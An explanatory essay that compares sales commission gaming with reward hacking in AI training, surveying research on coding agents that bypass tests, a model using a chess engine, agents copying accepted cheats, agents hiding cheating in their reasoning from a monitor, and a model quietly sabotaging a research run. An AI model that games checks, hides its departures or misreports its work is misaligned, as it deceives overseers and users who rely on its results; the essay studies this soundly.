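A salesperson who tries a new trick spends time on it and may lose a customer. If only one idea in 10,000 reveals a particular loophole, a salesperson who tries a new idea every week would need about 190 years to find it. A training run with a million attempts would find it about 100 times, and each time the algorithm would make the model more likely to use it again. Every copy of the trained model would then have the habit, whereas a salesperson has to tell colleagues about a good trick for it to spread, and may prefer not to.

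People make up for this by searching less blindly. Anyone who reads a pay plan can work out, without trying it, that an April order would earn them more if they booked it in March. Training by reward can strengthen a trick only if the model sometimes tries it, and some models never do. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models on coding tasks with three known loopholes, such as ending the program before the tests ran. When the instructions described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat. In another version, the instructions left out the loopholes, and the researchers instead taught the models about them beforehand with some 70,000 invented documents. Two of the four then never learned to cheat, even though the researchers had adjusted the training to make the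 models try a wider range of answers.

A developer should therefore expect stranger loopholes than a sales manager would, but can't assume that training will find every loophole that exists.

### What does each know about the measure?

A firm has to tell salespeople how it calculates their pay, or the pay plan can't motivate them. Training, by contrast, will raise a model's reward even if the developer keeps the reward formula from the model.

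But models often have information about the measure, and it changes what they do. Vaid gave agents tasks from ImpossibleBench, each with one faulty test that no correct program could pass, and told them not to bypass the tests. When Vaid added a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. The late snapshot of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested also behaved differently depending on what it had read about its grader.

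Pressure from a person can lead a model to game a measure, just as explaining the measure to it can. In *Chasing the Public Score*, users kept asking coding agents to improve their score on a file whose correct answers were in the agents' workspace. On a simple task, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both exploited the answers within ten rounds. Bankers at Wells Fargo also cheated more as their goals rose, but they had known from the start how the bank would judge them. The parallel is close here, except that a developer can choose how much a model learns about the grading.

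### What does each risk if caught?

Wells Fargo dismissed thousands of employees for sales violations. A model in use has no job or income to lose, and its weights stay the same after someone catches it cheating. A threat can still influence the model, but only as text that makes some actions more likely.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how such a threat lost its effect. The agents were working on mathematical proofs, and one found a way to get false proofs accepted. Some agents refused to cheat at first but began to after seeing others cheat without consequences. One of them reasoned that the threatening prompt "now appears to be a bluff". A salesperson who sees colleagues go unpunished for opening fake accounts could reach the same conclusion.

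News of a punishment also had some effect in Vaid's experiments, where the agents themselves had nothing to lose. When the team's record listed a colleague's cheat as accepted, 96 percent of agents copied it. The share fell to 68 percent when the record included an added line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the colleague.

Getting caught has lasting consequences for a model only if a developer uses the result in training. Training then makes the penalised behaviour less likely, but it may also reinforce cheating that escapes detection. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which developers based part of the agents' reward on a monitor that read their reasoning. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it. Unlike a firm that dismisses an employee, a developer that retrains a model still has to check how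 it has changed.

### Does a model understand the true goal?

A salesperson who calls dead lines knows that the firm wants customers, but a model that breaks the spirit of a task may have misunderstood the task. The question of whether a model had misunderstood came up in an early test, in which OpenAI's o1-preview had to beat a much stronger chess program. Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* quotes the model, which wrote in its notes while losing that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game".

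*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes a similar test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, run in November 2026. According to the model's instructions, the test measured "your ability to play chess", and only a win would score. The computer had a chess engine, a program that finds strong moves. The model used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned it in its final answers.

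Hoang suspected that a model trained to use tools might count them as part of its ability, so the next version linked to a short file that defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The model read the file, played all five games without the engine and lost them all. When "own reasoning" replaced "ability" in the instructions, the model used the engine in one game out of ten. With a file that said only "Your own knowledge", it used the engine in three out of ten.

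These samples are small, but a change from 20 out of 20 to 0 out of 5 is too large to be chance. The scoring rule also stayed the same, so the model gave up its only realistic way to score. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that it would do anything to win. The result fits Hoang's view that failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking a stated one.

The result could also mean, less comfortingly, that the model obeys explicit rules and exploits whatever they leave out. A reader, Brendan Long, objected that Hoang could keep trying new wordings until one worked, while someone with a real task needs to know beforehand that the model will do what they intended. Hoang had tried 41 versions to find the shortest ones that worked. A sales manager rarely has to define "ability", because most employees share enough of the manager's assumptions to know what it means, even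 if some then choose to ignore them.

Misreading explains other cases less well. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, AI judges classified 57 percent of submitted solutions as reward hacking. Instructions that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only about 6 points. General advice about validity may be too vague to rule out a particular shortcut, so this is weaker evidence than if agents had broken a rule that named the shortcut. Vaid's instructions included such a rule, telling agents not to write code that singles out the test cases, and many wrote such code anyway.

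*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) argues that such hacks are deliberate. Models acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning and dismissed legitimate alternatives, and a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. The repetition is weak evidence, since a model that had misread the rules would also keep making the same mistake. The written reasoning is better evidence, and it agrees with an earlier METR finding, summarised by Kouremetis, that models showed awareness that their behaviour was not what users intended. But written reasoning can also hide cheating. Golechha and colleagues found that a penalty for straying from the original model led some models to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

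Some conduct is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. Anthropic reports that, in a test, Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged a research project by replacing key values with zeros. The model let the run appear successful and disclosed the change only when asked directly. It was objecting to the experiment rather than trying to raise a score, so this was not gaming. But the case shows that a model can hide a departure from its instructions.

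The practical test, which Hoang used, is to rewrite the rule until it can be read only one way and see whether the behaviour stops. If it does, the model resembles the representative who logs voicemails as conversations because nobody has defined "conversation".

### Does either care about honesty?

Economists long assumed that people would lie whenever it paid and nobody could find out. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies that tested this assumption. In a typical study, people roll a die in private, report the number and receive more money for higher numbers. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but researchers can compare the group's average with the average that honest reports would produce.

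If the die pays a dollar per point, honest people would take home $3.50 on average, and people who always claimed a six would take home $6. The average across the studies, which covered 44,390 people in 47 countries, works out to about $4.10, so people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the stakes up to 500-fold barely changed this, and people who reported repeatedly lied less.

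Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why. Participants lied less when the researchers could see the true result, even though the participants stayed anonymous. They lied more when a high result was likely, which made reporting one less suspicious. Of the explanations the researchers tested, only those that combined a wish to be honest with a wish to seem honest fit the results.

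These experiments measured lying, which is closer to fraud than to gaming. The representative who calls dead lines keeps an accurate log, so a reluctance to lie doesn't stop the calls. This may be one reason gaming is so common among people who would not falsify a record. If a handbook defines "conversation", some gaming becomes lying, and many people will then stop. Others won't, since most callers in Flory and colleagues' contest made at least one false entry.

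Research on models offers no comparable average. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), models publicly announced what they would do in a strategic game and then chose what to do. Their average lying rates ranged from 54 percent for DeepSeek-v3.2 to 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. But the models, unlike the die-rollers, were instructed to maximise their own outcome, so a model that broke a promise may have been following that instruction.

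A different game produced a more favourable result. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) put eight models in the position of an adviser who gains if the client believes a number is higher than it is. The models exaggerated, but always by exactly the amount of their bias. An adviser who wanted the client's estimate to be 5 too high would report a true 20 as 25, and a client who knew this could subtract 5. The more capable models could also work out a vaguer message that hides information, but using it usually left them worse off, so the experiment can't show what they would do if vagueness were to their advantage.

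*Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that reasoning before answering made several open models more honest, but cautioned against treating this as evidence of intent. A firm mainly needs to know whether the behaviour is dependable. People's reluctance to lie was fairly stable across countries and stakes, while cheating rates in Gray Swan's tracker differed widely between models. An employer can therefore expect some honesty from most new employees, but has to test each new model for it.

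### How misconduct spreads

Cheating can spread from one task to another within a single model. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to hack coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Golechha and colleagues at AISI tested whether this also happens in open models.

Anthropic's result also appeared in the open models, but unevenly. One of the worst models, a version of Olmo 7B, misbehaved 65 percent of the time in a test of whether it would frame a colleague, but no more than 5.5 percent of the time in three other tests. Even this model's overall increase in misbehavior was uncertain, because a copy that went through the same training without the loopholes also became slightly worse. The increase was clearer in the larger Olmo 32B. The open models were smaller than Anthropic's and were trained differently, so the mixed result doesn't refute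 the original one. But it means a developer can't assume that a model that cheats on tests will misbehave everywhere.

Cheating can also spread between agents without any training. In Vaid's teams, where agents could read a record of each other's submissions, the 94 percent cheating rate after an accepted cheat compares with 4 percent among agents who saw only honest work. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect. The cheats came from the agents' own teammates, so problems that invite cheating would have produced both more cheats in the record and more agents who would have cheated anyway. Vaid avoided this in a later experiment by planting the cheats:

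| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still large, though GPT-5.6 Luna's starting rate is far above 4 percent. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid suggests that agents may copy an accepted cheat because it works as permission, or because it shows them how to pass a test that every correct program fails. Agents often cited the acceptance in their reasoning, and they copied a cheat less often when the record labelled it rejected. But most still copied it, so seeing the method seems to matter too.

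A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82 percent when the record showed it as accepted. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Without labels, cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds if honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 percent if they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

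DeepMind's 100 agents worked on a platform that added every accepted proof to a shared library. Agents looking there for good techniques found the false proofs and copied the method. According to The Next Web, 14 percent of the agents cheated and 24 percent reported the cheating. The other 62 percent never noticed it and kept working on hard proofs until no problems were left.

Evidence is mixed on whether people cheat more when others do. Vaid cites research in which people broke rules more often after seeing signs that others had done so. Some managers at Wells Fargo encouraged staff to sell unwanted products, and Markey and Reichheld describe managers who suggest coaching customers on survey answers. But in a die-rolling experiment, Abeler and colleagues shifted people's beliefs about how often others reported the high-paying result by more than 20 percentage points, and this did not change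 what people reported. This doesn't rule out contagion in a sales office, because guessing what strangers do in a laboratory is a much weaker influence than watching a colleague win a bonus. However, Vaid's agents may have copied others partly because they had not found a way to cheat by themselves, whereas the people in the die-rolling experiment already knew how to lie.

The influence also usually lasts longer in people than in models. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were far more likely to cheat on the next problem in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39 percent against 32 percent. A salesperson who learns a trick from a colleague takes it to the next job, but a model in use loses it when the conversation ends, unless someone saves the work in a shared record or trains a model on it.

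In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) looked for the same effect in an ordinary software project by planting an approved test hack in the code and running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 200 times. None of the runs copied or removed the hack. Mawer concludes that the danger comes from a team's rules for accepting work, not from old code. That may be right, but a Claude model was also the exception in Vaid's experiments, so the choice of model could explain the result. Claude models are not always the exception, however, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

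### When the model does the selling

Firms now use AI models to write sales pitches and answer customers, as salespeople do. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when developers train such a model to win sales. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote pairs of pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. Another AI model played 20 different customers and chose between the pitches. The researchers then trained each model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

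The trained models sometimes made things up. One pitch for a watch case mentioned a "soft and flexible silicone material" that wasn't in the product description. In the figures that follow, the sales gain is how many percentage points above 50% the trained model scored against its untrained version. The share of pitches with misrepresentations changed as follows.

| Model and training | Sales gain | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
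|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, preferred pitches | +0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | +0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, preferred pitches | +6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | +5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |

El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different methods of training Llama. The increases in deception are also small in absolute terms. If each model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, Qwen's largest increase was from about 9 false pitches to about 15, and it brought almost no extra sales. Training did make Llama's pitches more persuasive, since human shoppers preferred the trained versions in 520 of 925 comparisons. In a related test with social media posts, training made Llama's posts more accurate.

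The experiment is better evidence of how deception can arise than of how much to expect. The models were instructed to be truthful, but false claims spread because customers who could not check them sometimes preferred them. A human salesperson on commission has the same incentive, but may feel guilty about lying or lose the customer who discovers that the case is not silicone. The training included neither restraint, since the simulated customers never received the product.

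Larger simulations give similar results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested organisations of AI agents on 12 simulated consulting and software tasks, and that the organisations improved their business scores but lagged on ethics.

In customer service, the vendor's pay could add to the problem. Suppose a vendor charges a firm for each query its AI agent resolves, and counts a query as resolved if the customer doesn't write again within a day. Of 1,000 customers, the agent helps 600, and the other 400 need a person. If 150 of those 400 can't find out how to reach one and give up, the vendor can bill for 750 queries, including 150 from customers who gave up. Training the agent on the same count would reward any answer that stops customers from writing, whether it solves their problem or makes them give up.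 Virgin Media's agents cut callers off because their commission scheme rewarded it, and at least some of them must have known what they were doing. The AI agent could learn to put customers off in a similar way without the vendor or the firm deciding that it should.

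## Can better pay plans and rewards prevent gaming?

A firm can respond to gaming by changing how much it pays, what it pays for and when it pays. Developers can change an AI system's reward in similar ways. Most of these changes stop some tricks and leave others as rewarding as before.

### Weaker incentives and shorter training

In the dead-line example, a lower commission rate limited the damage without improving the mix of work. If the measure is good, a low rate mostly reduces useful effort.

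Training a model is different, because early gains in reward often come from better answers and later ones from the reward model's mistakes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured where this change happens. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and then optimised language models against these.

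They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. The other method was training by reward. If *d* is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, the gain in true quality was close to:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- training by reward: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, picking the best of 10 answers raises true quality by 0.83, the best of 150 by 1.00, the best of 1,000 by 0.95 and the best of 60,000 by 0.66. The small reward model's score rises throughout. When a model is trained by reward, the whole gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance at which quality peaked.

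Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more ratings reduced the decline. At any given divergence, true quality was the same with or without a penalty on divergence. The penalty only made training settle sooner, much as stopping early would. They cautioned that this result might depend on their settings, and that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

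Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, later found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, whichever is smaller. More comparisons therefore allow more optimisation, but going from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the logarithm only from 8.0 to 12.6, and the achievable gain by about a quarter. Their formula fitted their experiments closely, though they too used a large reward model in place of people.

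The penalty may also be more useful than it seemed in 2022. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results when the developer periodically resets the reference point, so that divergence is measured from the current model instead of the original one. Gradually weakening the penalty worked better than keeping it fixed, but not as well as these resets. The paper suggests that resets help because they keep the model near answers that the reward model has so far scored well.

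No single limit on divergence is safe for every model. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a model with 2.8 billion parameters deteriorated badly at a divergence where a smaller and a larger model from the same family did not. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's reward rose between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. By the end of the run, on a set of 320 questions, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right. The answers had also become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. A developer who wants to stop training when true quality peaks therefore needs a separate check on it, or a cautious rule like Karwowski and colleagues', which gives up part of the gain.

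### Removing the thresholds

Under the accelerating commission described at the start, a $50,000 sale earned the representative $6,000 in one quarter and $4,000 in another. Under a flat 8 percent commission, it earns $4,000 in either, so the representative has no reason to move it from one quarter to the other. If a firm uses the same formula every quarter, only a fixed percentage, with or without a salary, ensures that moving a sale never changes total pay.

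Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, made a broader case for such *linear* pay. They argued that it has an advantage partly because workers have many strategies available and can "undermine and exploit complicated, nonlinear functions" of the accounts. They also suspected that linear pay is popular because it works well in conditions nobody planned for, but admitted that their model did not demonstrate this effectively.

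Carroll (2015) proved a version of it in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*. In the paper's model, a firm knows some, but not all, of the things a worker can do, and it judges each pay plan by its worst possible outcome. Suppose the firm pays the representative a third of whatever they bring in. It knows of one selling method that reliably brings in $1,500, so the representative would earn $500, or $400 after subtracting $100 for effort. The representative may know other methods, including tricks, but will use one only if it also leaves at least $400 on average. Their pay must therefore average at least $400, and because the firm keeps twice what it pays out, it is sure of at least $800 on average.

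A $500 bonus for bringing in $1,000 would also leave the representative $400 from the known method. But suppose the representative finds an effortless method that brings in exactly $1,000 slightly more than four times in five, and otherwise nothing. That method pays the representative more than the known one, and the firm keeps only about $400. Carroll showed that no other fixed formula guarantees the firm more than the best linear one does. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, later showed that a firm can usually do better by drawing the percentage at random, if it relies on the random draw to protect it from the worst case, though few salespeople would welcome a commission rate set this way.

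The guarantee holds only if the output a firm measures is the output it values, and many firms can't meet that condition. A fixed sum per call is linear, but it still pays for calls to dead lines. Commission on revenue has a milder form of the same problem. If a representative on 8 percent commission gives a $5,000 discount to avoid a week of negotiation, the representative loses $400 and the firm loses $4,600. Paying on profit margin would reduce that temptation, provided the firm can work out the margin on each sale. When the drug company replaced its quota bonus with a commission, the dips in sales after early success disappeared, but salespeople visited fewer doctors.

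Rewards for AI models can have thresholds too. If a program must pass all ten tests to earn anything, an honest attempt that passes seven earns nothing. On a hard task, the only attempts that earn a reward may then be tricks. Partial credit lets training reinforce honest attempts that pass only some of the tests, which should help most where complete solutions are rare. But a program that prints stored answers still gets full marks, so training can still produce programs that do this.

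### More measures

Many firms try to catch gaming by setting a second measure against the first, such as cancellations against sales. Suppose that a unit of effort spent on suitable customers brings one sale that lasts, while a unit spent on pressuring reluctant customers brings two sales that both fall through. If e₁ and e₂ are the two kinds of effort, then:

- sales = e₁ + 2e₂
- cancellations = 2e₂
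- sales − cancellations = e₁

A firm that pays on the difference between the two measures gets undistorted effort, which no commission on sales alone could produce. The trick that raises one measure also raises the other, so subtracting one from the other removes its effect.

Adding the number of signed contracts as a second measure would not help, because pressure raises that figure exactly as it raises sales. Any weighted average of the two would still reward pressure twice as much as good selling. Averaging would reduce any separate recording errors in the two figures, but not the distortion.

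Even a good pair of measures can become less effective if one of them has a cut-off. If the firm counts only cancellations within 90 days, and half of the reluctant customers cancel later, the difference becomes e₁ + e₂. The best commission rate then achieves half of the possible surplus, compared with a fifth when commission is based on sales alone. A salesperson who learns the cut-off can persuade more customers to wait until day 91 to cancel.

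Developers often combine several reward models in an *ensemble*, on the theory that if one scores a bad answer too highly, the others will not. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on conversation and summarising, using reward models that were about equally accurate on ordinary answers but had different random starting points. Their scores differed much more on answers that training had optimised, especially if the models had differed from the earliest stage of training, when a model learns from general text. Two such models usually gave their top scores to different answers from the same set of 16.

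Combining reward models into an ensemble makes use of this disagreement, and it helped somewhat. When a single reward model of the largest size picked the best of many summaries, a judge preferred the pick to the original model's summary 85.3 percent of the time. The figure was 87.3 percent for an ensemble of five that shared their early training, and 90 percent for an ensemble of five that did not. However, the judge was trained on the same ratings as the ensemble, so it may have shared some of its mistakes. A judge with no access to those ratings found more reward hacking.

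Five hacks survived because every reward model in the ensemble scored them highly. In the rating data, about 8 percent of conversational answers were in list form, among both the answers raters preferred and those they rejected. After training against the ensemble, about half of the answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because fewer claims meant fewer chances for error. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training pushes answers far from the rating data, where all the reward models can make the same error.

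*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that if the errors of several reward models cancel out on average, the shortfall in true quality shrinks with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many. If the models share a bias, adding more only brings training closer to what that bias favours. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a case of this in school mathematics. With several AI evaluators instead of one, the reward rose more smoothly, but in a long training run it kept rising after the share of correct answers began to fall.

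Two checks that fail in different ways would be a better counterpart to sales and cancellations. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys several checks, including reward models that check each step of an argument as well as its result. Such a reward model penalises a model that reaches the right answer by luck or through an invalid step. This adds information that five copies of an answer-checker would lack, though the model being judged may still find invalid steps that the reward model accepts.

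### Shorter periods

A salesperson who has a bad first two weeks may give up on a monthly quota. Chung and Narayandas tested whether daily quotas would prevent this at a Swedish electronics chain. Its staff earned a commission that rose in five steps, from 0.27 percent for averaging $140 in sales an hour to 2 percent for averaging $250. In May 2015 most stores began to calculate the average daily instead of monthly, with the same quotas and rates.

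Chung and Narayandas estimate that daily quotas raised sales per hour by 4.9 percent. The weakest quarter of salespeople sold 18 percent more and the next quarter 7 percent more, while the best sold slightly less, though that fall could be due to chance. In the first half of the month, the best salespeople clearly did worse on daily quotas. The researchers infer that these salespeople gave up after a slow morning, which they had no reason to do under a monthly quota.

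Under the shorter period, staff also sold more items at lower average prices, which the researchers expect to hurt profits because expensive items carry higher margins. Returns fell as a share of sales, although managers had feared that daily pressure would lead staff to push unwanted products, since the firm did not deduct returns from commission.

The overall gain is less certain than these patterns. The comparison lasted only about a month, and the comparison group had only 26 people in five stores, which the researchers chose with the managers' help. Average sales per hour rose by 10 percent in the stores that switched and by 9 percent in those that did not. The estimate of 4.9 percent is probably larger than that difference because it averages percentage changes, so a weak seller's jump counts as much as a strong seller's. The chain's total revenue may have risen by much less than 4.9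 percent.

Developers face a similar choice between rewarding a finished task and rewarding each step. Rewarding each step gives a model something to learn from when it rarely finishes. But frequent rewards could also favour whatever earns the next reward quickly, as daily quotas favoured cheap items. For example, a model rewarded for every valid step can add valid steps that don't help it finish the task.

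### Bonuses paid in advance

Behavioural economists have often advised firms to pay bonuses up front and take them back from anyone who misses the target, because people tend to work harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. A car manufacturer wanted to do this across its American dealer network, but Pierce and colleagues persuaded it to run a randomised trial first, with 294 dealerships and $66 million in bonuses.

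The manufacturer set each dealer two monthly targets, one for each of two groups of models. A dealer who sold at least 110 percent of a target earned $700 or $800 for every car in that group sold that month. For a dealer with average targets, the car that reached the 110 percent threshold was worth $22,300 in one group and $12,000 in the other. From May 2017, 140 dealers received these bonuses at the start of the month and had to return whatever they failed to earn. The other 154 dealers could earn the same amounts but continued to receive them after the month ended.

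Over four months, the dealers with advance bonuses sold an estimated 2.31 fewer cars each per month, a fall of 3.8 percent. The lost revenue came to about $45 million, and the researchers calculate that a year of the scheme across the whole network would have cost more than $1 billion. The estimate is imprecise. If advance payment had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. Only 24 percent of eligible dealers took part, and those who refused might have reacted differently. Still, the trial gives the manufacturer no reason to expect the large gain it had hoped for.

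The models with the smaller bonus accounted for the whole fall, with sales dropping by about 15 percent. Sales of the models with the larger bonus barely changed on average, but far fewer dealers finished just below the target for those models. Some sold enough extra cars to keep the bonus, and others fell further behind. Pierce and colleagues suggest that dealers neglected the small bonus to protect the large one. In months when a dealer had no chance of the large bonus, advance payment seemed to increase sales of the small-bonus models.

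They illustrate the mechanism with a seller who has a target of 10 for each of two products and earns 1 per sale. The seller can sell 10 of each and earn 20, or sell 9 of the first and 12 of the second and earn 21. If the seller is paid in advance and feels each unit of shortfall as an extra loss of 2, the second strategy is worth only 19. The seller chooses the first, and the firm makes one fewer sale. Fear of loss can lead people to avoid losses without working harder.

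The laboratory studies behind the advice mostly used simple tasks in which people could avoid a loss only by working harder. Pierce and colleagues cite a review that found large average benefits in the laboratory and almost none in real workplaces. The idea has no obvious use in AI training, because if a developer credits every attempt with the full reward and then takes it back from those that fail, each attempt ends up with the reward it would have had anyway.

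### Commission that waits for the renewal

A firm can also delay payment. Suppose a representative earns $4,000 for signing a customer, half immediately and half if the customer renews after a year. A suitable customer with a 90 percent chance of renewing would earn the representative $3,800 on average, and an unsuitable one with a 20 percent chance would earn them $2,400. If the firm paid the whole commission at signing, either customer would earn the representative $4,000, and the representative would pursue whichever was easier to persuade.

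In the study by Minkyung Kim and colleagues, pay that depended on later repayments led Mexican loan officers to choose better borrowers. But the officers also looked after their borrowers until the loans ended, whereas a software representative usually hands the customer to a colleague. The second $2,000 then depends on that colleague's work, the product and whether the customer's business survives. The firm may have to offer more in total to make up for the uncertainty, and will need a rule for representatives who leave before the year is out.

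Deferring pay also moves the gaming to a later date. A representative can write an automatic renewal into the contract, or promise the customer a discount in the second year. Paying the second half as a share of the renewal revenue would make such discounts less attractive to the representative, but representatives would still be paid for customers who renew only because nobody cancelled in time.

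A developer could similarly reward a coding agent based on whether its program still worked six months later. This would catch some work that passes the tests and then fails in use. But a training run needs rewards for a huge number of attempts, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by the time those rewards arrived.

### Salary and a manager's judgement

The remaining option is to stop paying on a measure. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a homeowner does best to pay a builder a fixed fee if the builder's unmeasured work matters enough. A sales manager who pays a salary and listens to a few calls can notice that a representative is dialling closed offices, even if no rule forbids it. The manager can also allow for a factory closure or a poor territory, which a formula would include only if someone had thought of them beforehand.

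But a salary does not remove the incentive if the manager still decides on raises and promotions, because the representative then does best by pleasing the manager. If an hour preparing a presentation for the manager improves the representative's rating as much as three hours with customers, the rating has the same kind of distortion as a call count. Managers may also favour people they like, or people whose success makes the manager look good. The sales managers Benson studied kept some weak salespeople because they needed the orders to meet their own quotas, so a firm that relies on managers' judgement also has to consider how it pays them.

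Asking several managers helps if they see different parts of the job. If they all know the representative only from the Monday meeting, they will agree but miss the same things, like the reward models that all gave high scores to lists.

AI models trained on human ratings learn to please their raters in much the same way. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear, as a common result of such training, along with long answers and an authoritative tone. Raters tend to approve of all three, so training reinforces them. A manager who notices flattery can start to discount it right away, but a reward model keeps rewarding it until the developer collects new ratings and retrains it.

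## Which defences hold against an adversary that learns?

A firm that delays part of each commission until the customer renews will at first catch salespeople who sign unsuitable customers, but some will learn to write automatic renewals into the contract. A defence should therefore be judged by whether it still works after the other side has seen it and adapted.

People adapt by reading the rule, comparing notes with colleagues and trying things out. An AI model adapts mainly in training, where any attempt that gets past the defence earns the reward and becomes more likely. A defence that works on a model that never trained against it may therefore fail on one that did. A trained model can also try another approach within a single task if its first is blocked.

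### When everyone knows the rule

A defence is tested hardest when the adversary knows the full rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game in which a "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a "Contestant" can then spend money or effort to change their record. The paper's example is a school that wants to admit promising students. Studies have found that children from homes with many books do better at school, but parents who learn that the school counts books can buy more just to raise the count.

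Let x be an applicant's original record and y the record after any changes. The published rule f gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, h(x) is the correct decision, and c(x, y) is the cost of the change. Then:

- applicant's payoff = f(y) − c(x, y)
- school's payoff = share of applicants for whom f(y) = h(x)

Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 to the applicant, who will therefore change the record whenever that costs less than 2.

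Suppose admission is worth $2,000 to every family, a book costs $50, and the school wants to admit children whose homes originally had at least 100 books. If it admits everyone with 100 books, any family with at least 61 gains by buying enough to get in. If it requires 139 instead, a family with 100 books will spend $1,950 on the missing 39, but a family with 99 would have to spend $2,000 on 40 and has nothing to gain. The published rule then admits exactly the children the school wants, even though many families game it. But deserving families have to waste up to $1,950 each on extra books.

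The solution fails if the cost of books varies. A family that can get them for $25 can profitably buy 79, so it can get in with only 60 of its own. No single cut-off can then separate the two groups.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple form, as they do with books, where the cost depends only on how many the family has and how many it needs. They also proved that for costs in general, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large problem. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a rule that no small change would improve can be intractable, assuming that two classes of computing problem are different, as researchers believe.

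These results assume that the rule-maker knows how hard faking is. In practice, the choice of what to measure probably matters more than how the rule is computed. Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing the link to a malicious site defeats the purpose of sending it. Their rule did better than a standard one even when they had estimated the difficulty of faking only roughly and few spammers gamed it.

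The best features change only when the person really improves. If the school tested reading instead of counting books, many parents would respond by teaching their children to read. Similarly, a customer-success manager can easily inflate the number of log-ins, but would find it much harder to fake the number of invoices a customer sends with the software.

*Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior* shows that if any reasonable rule can get people to improve instead of gaming it, a simple linear rule can too. *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* makes a related case for linear rules when the rule-maker knows only some of the actions people might take, much as Carroll did for pay.

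### A field experiment in Kenya

Lenders in Kenya use phone apps to decide whom to lend to, based partly on how applicants use their phones, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their loan limits. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built a similar app and gave it to 1,557 people in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid cash to people who used their phones like, for example, a high earner.

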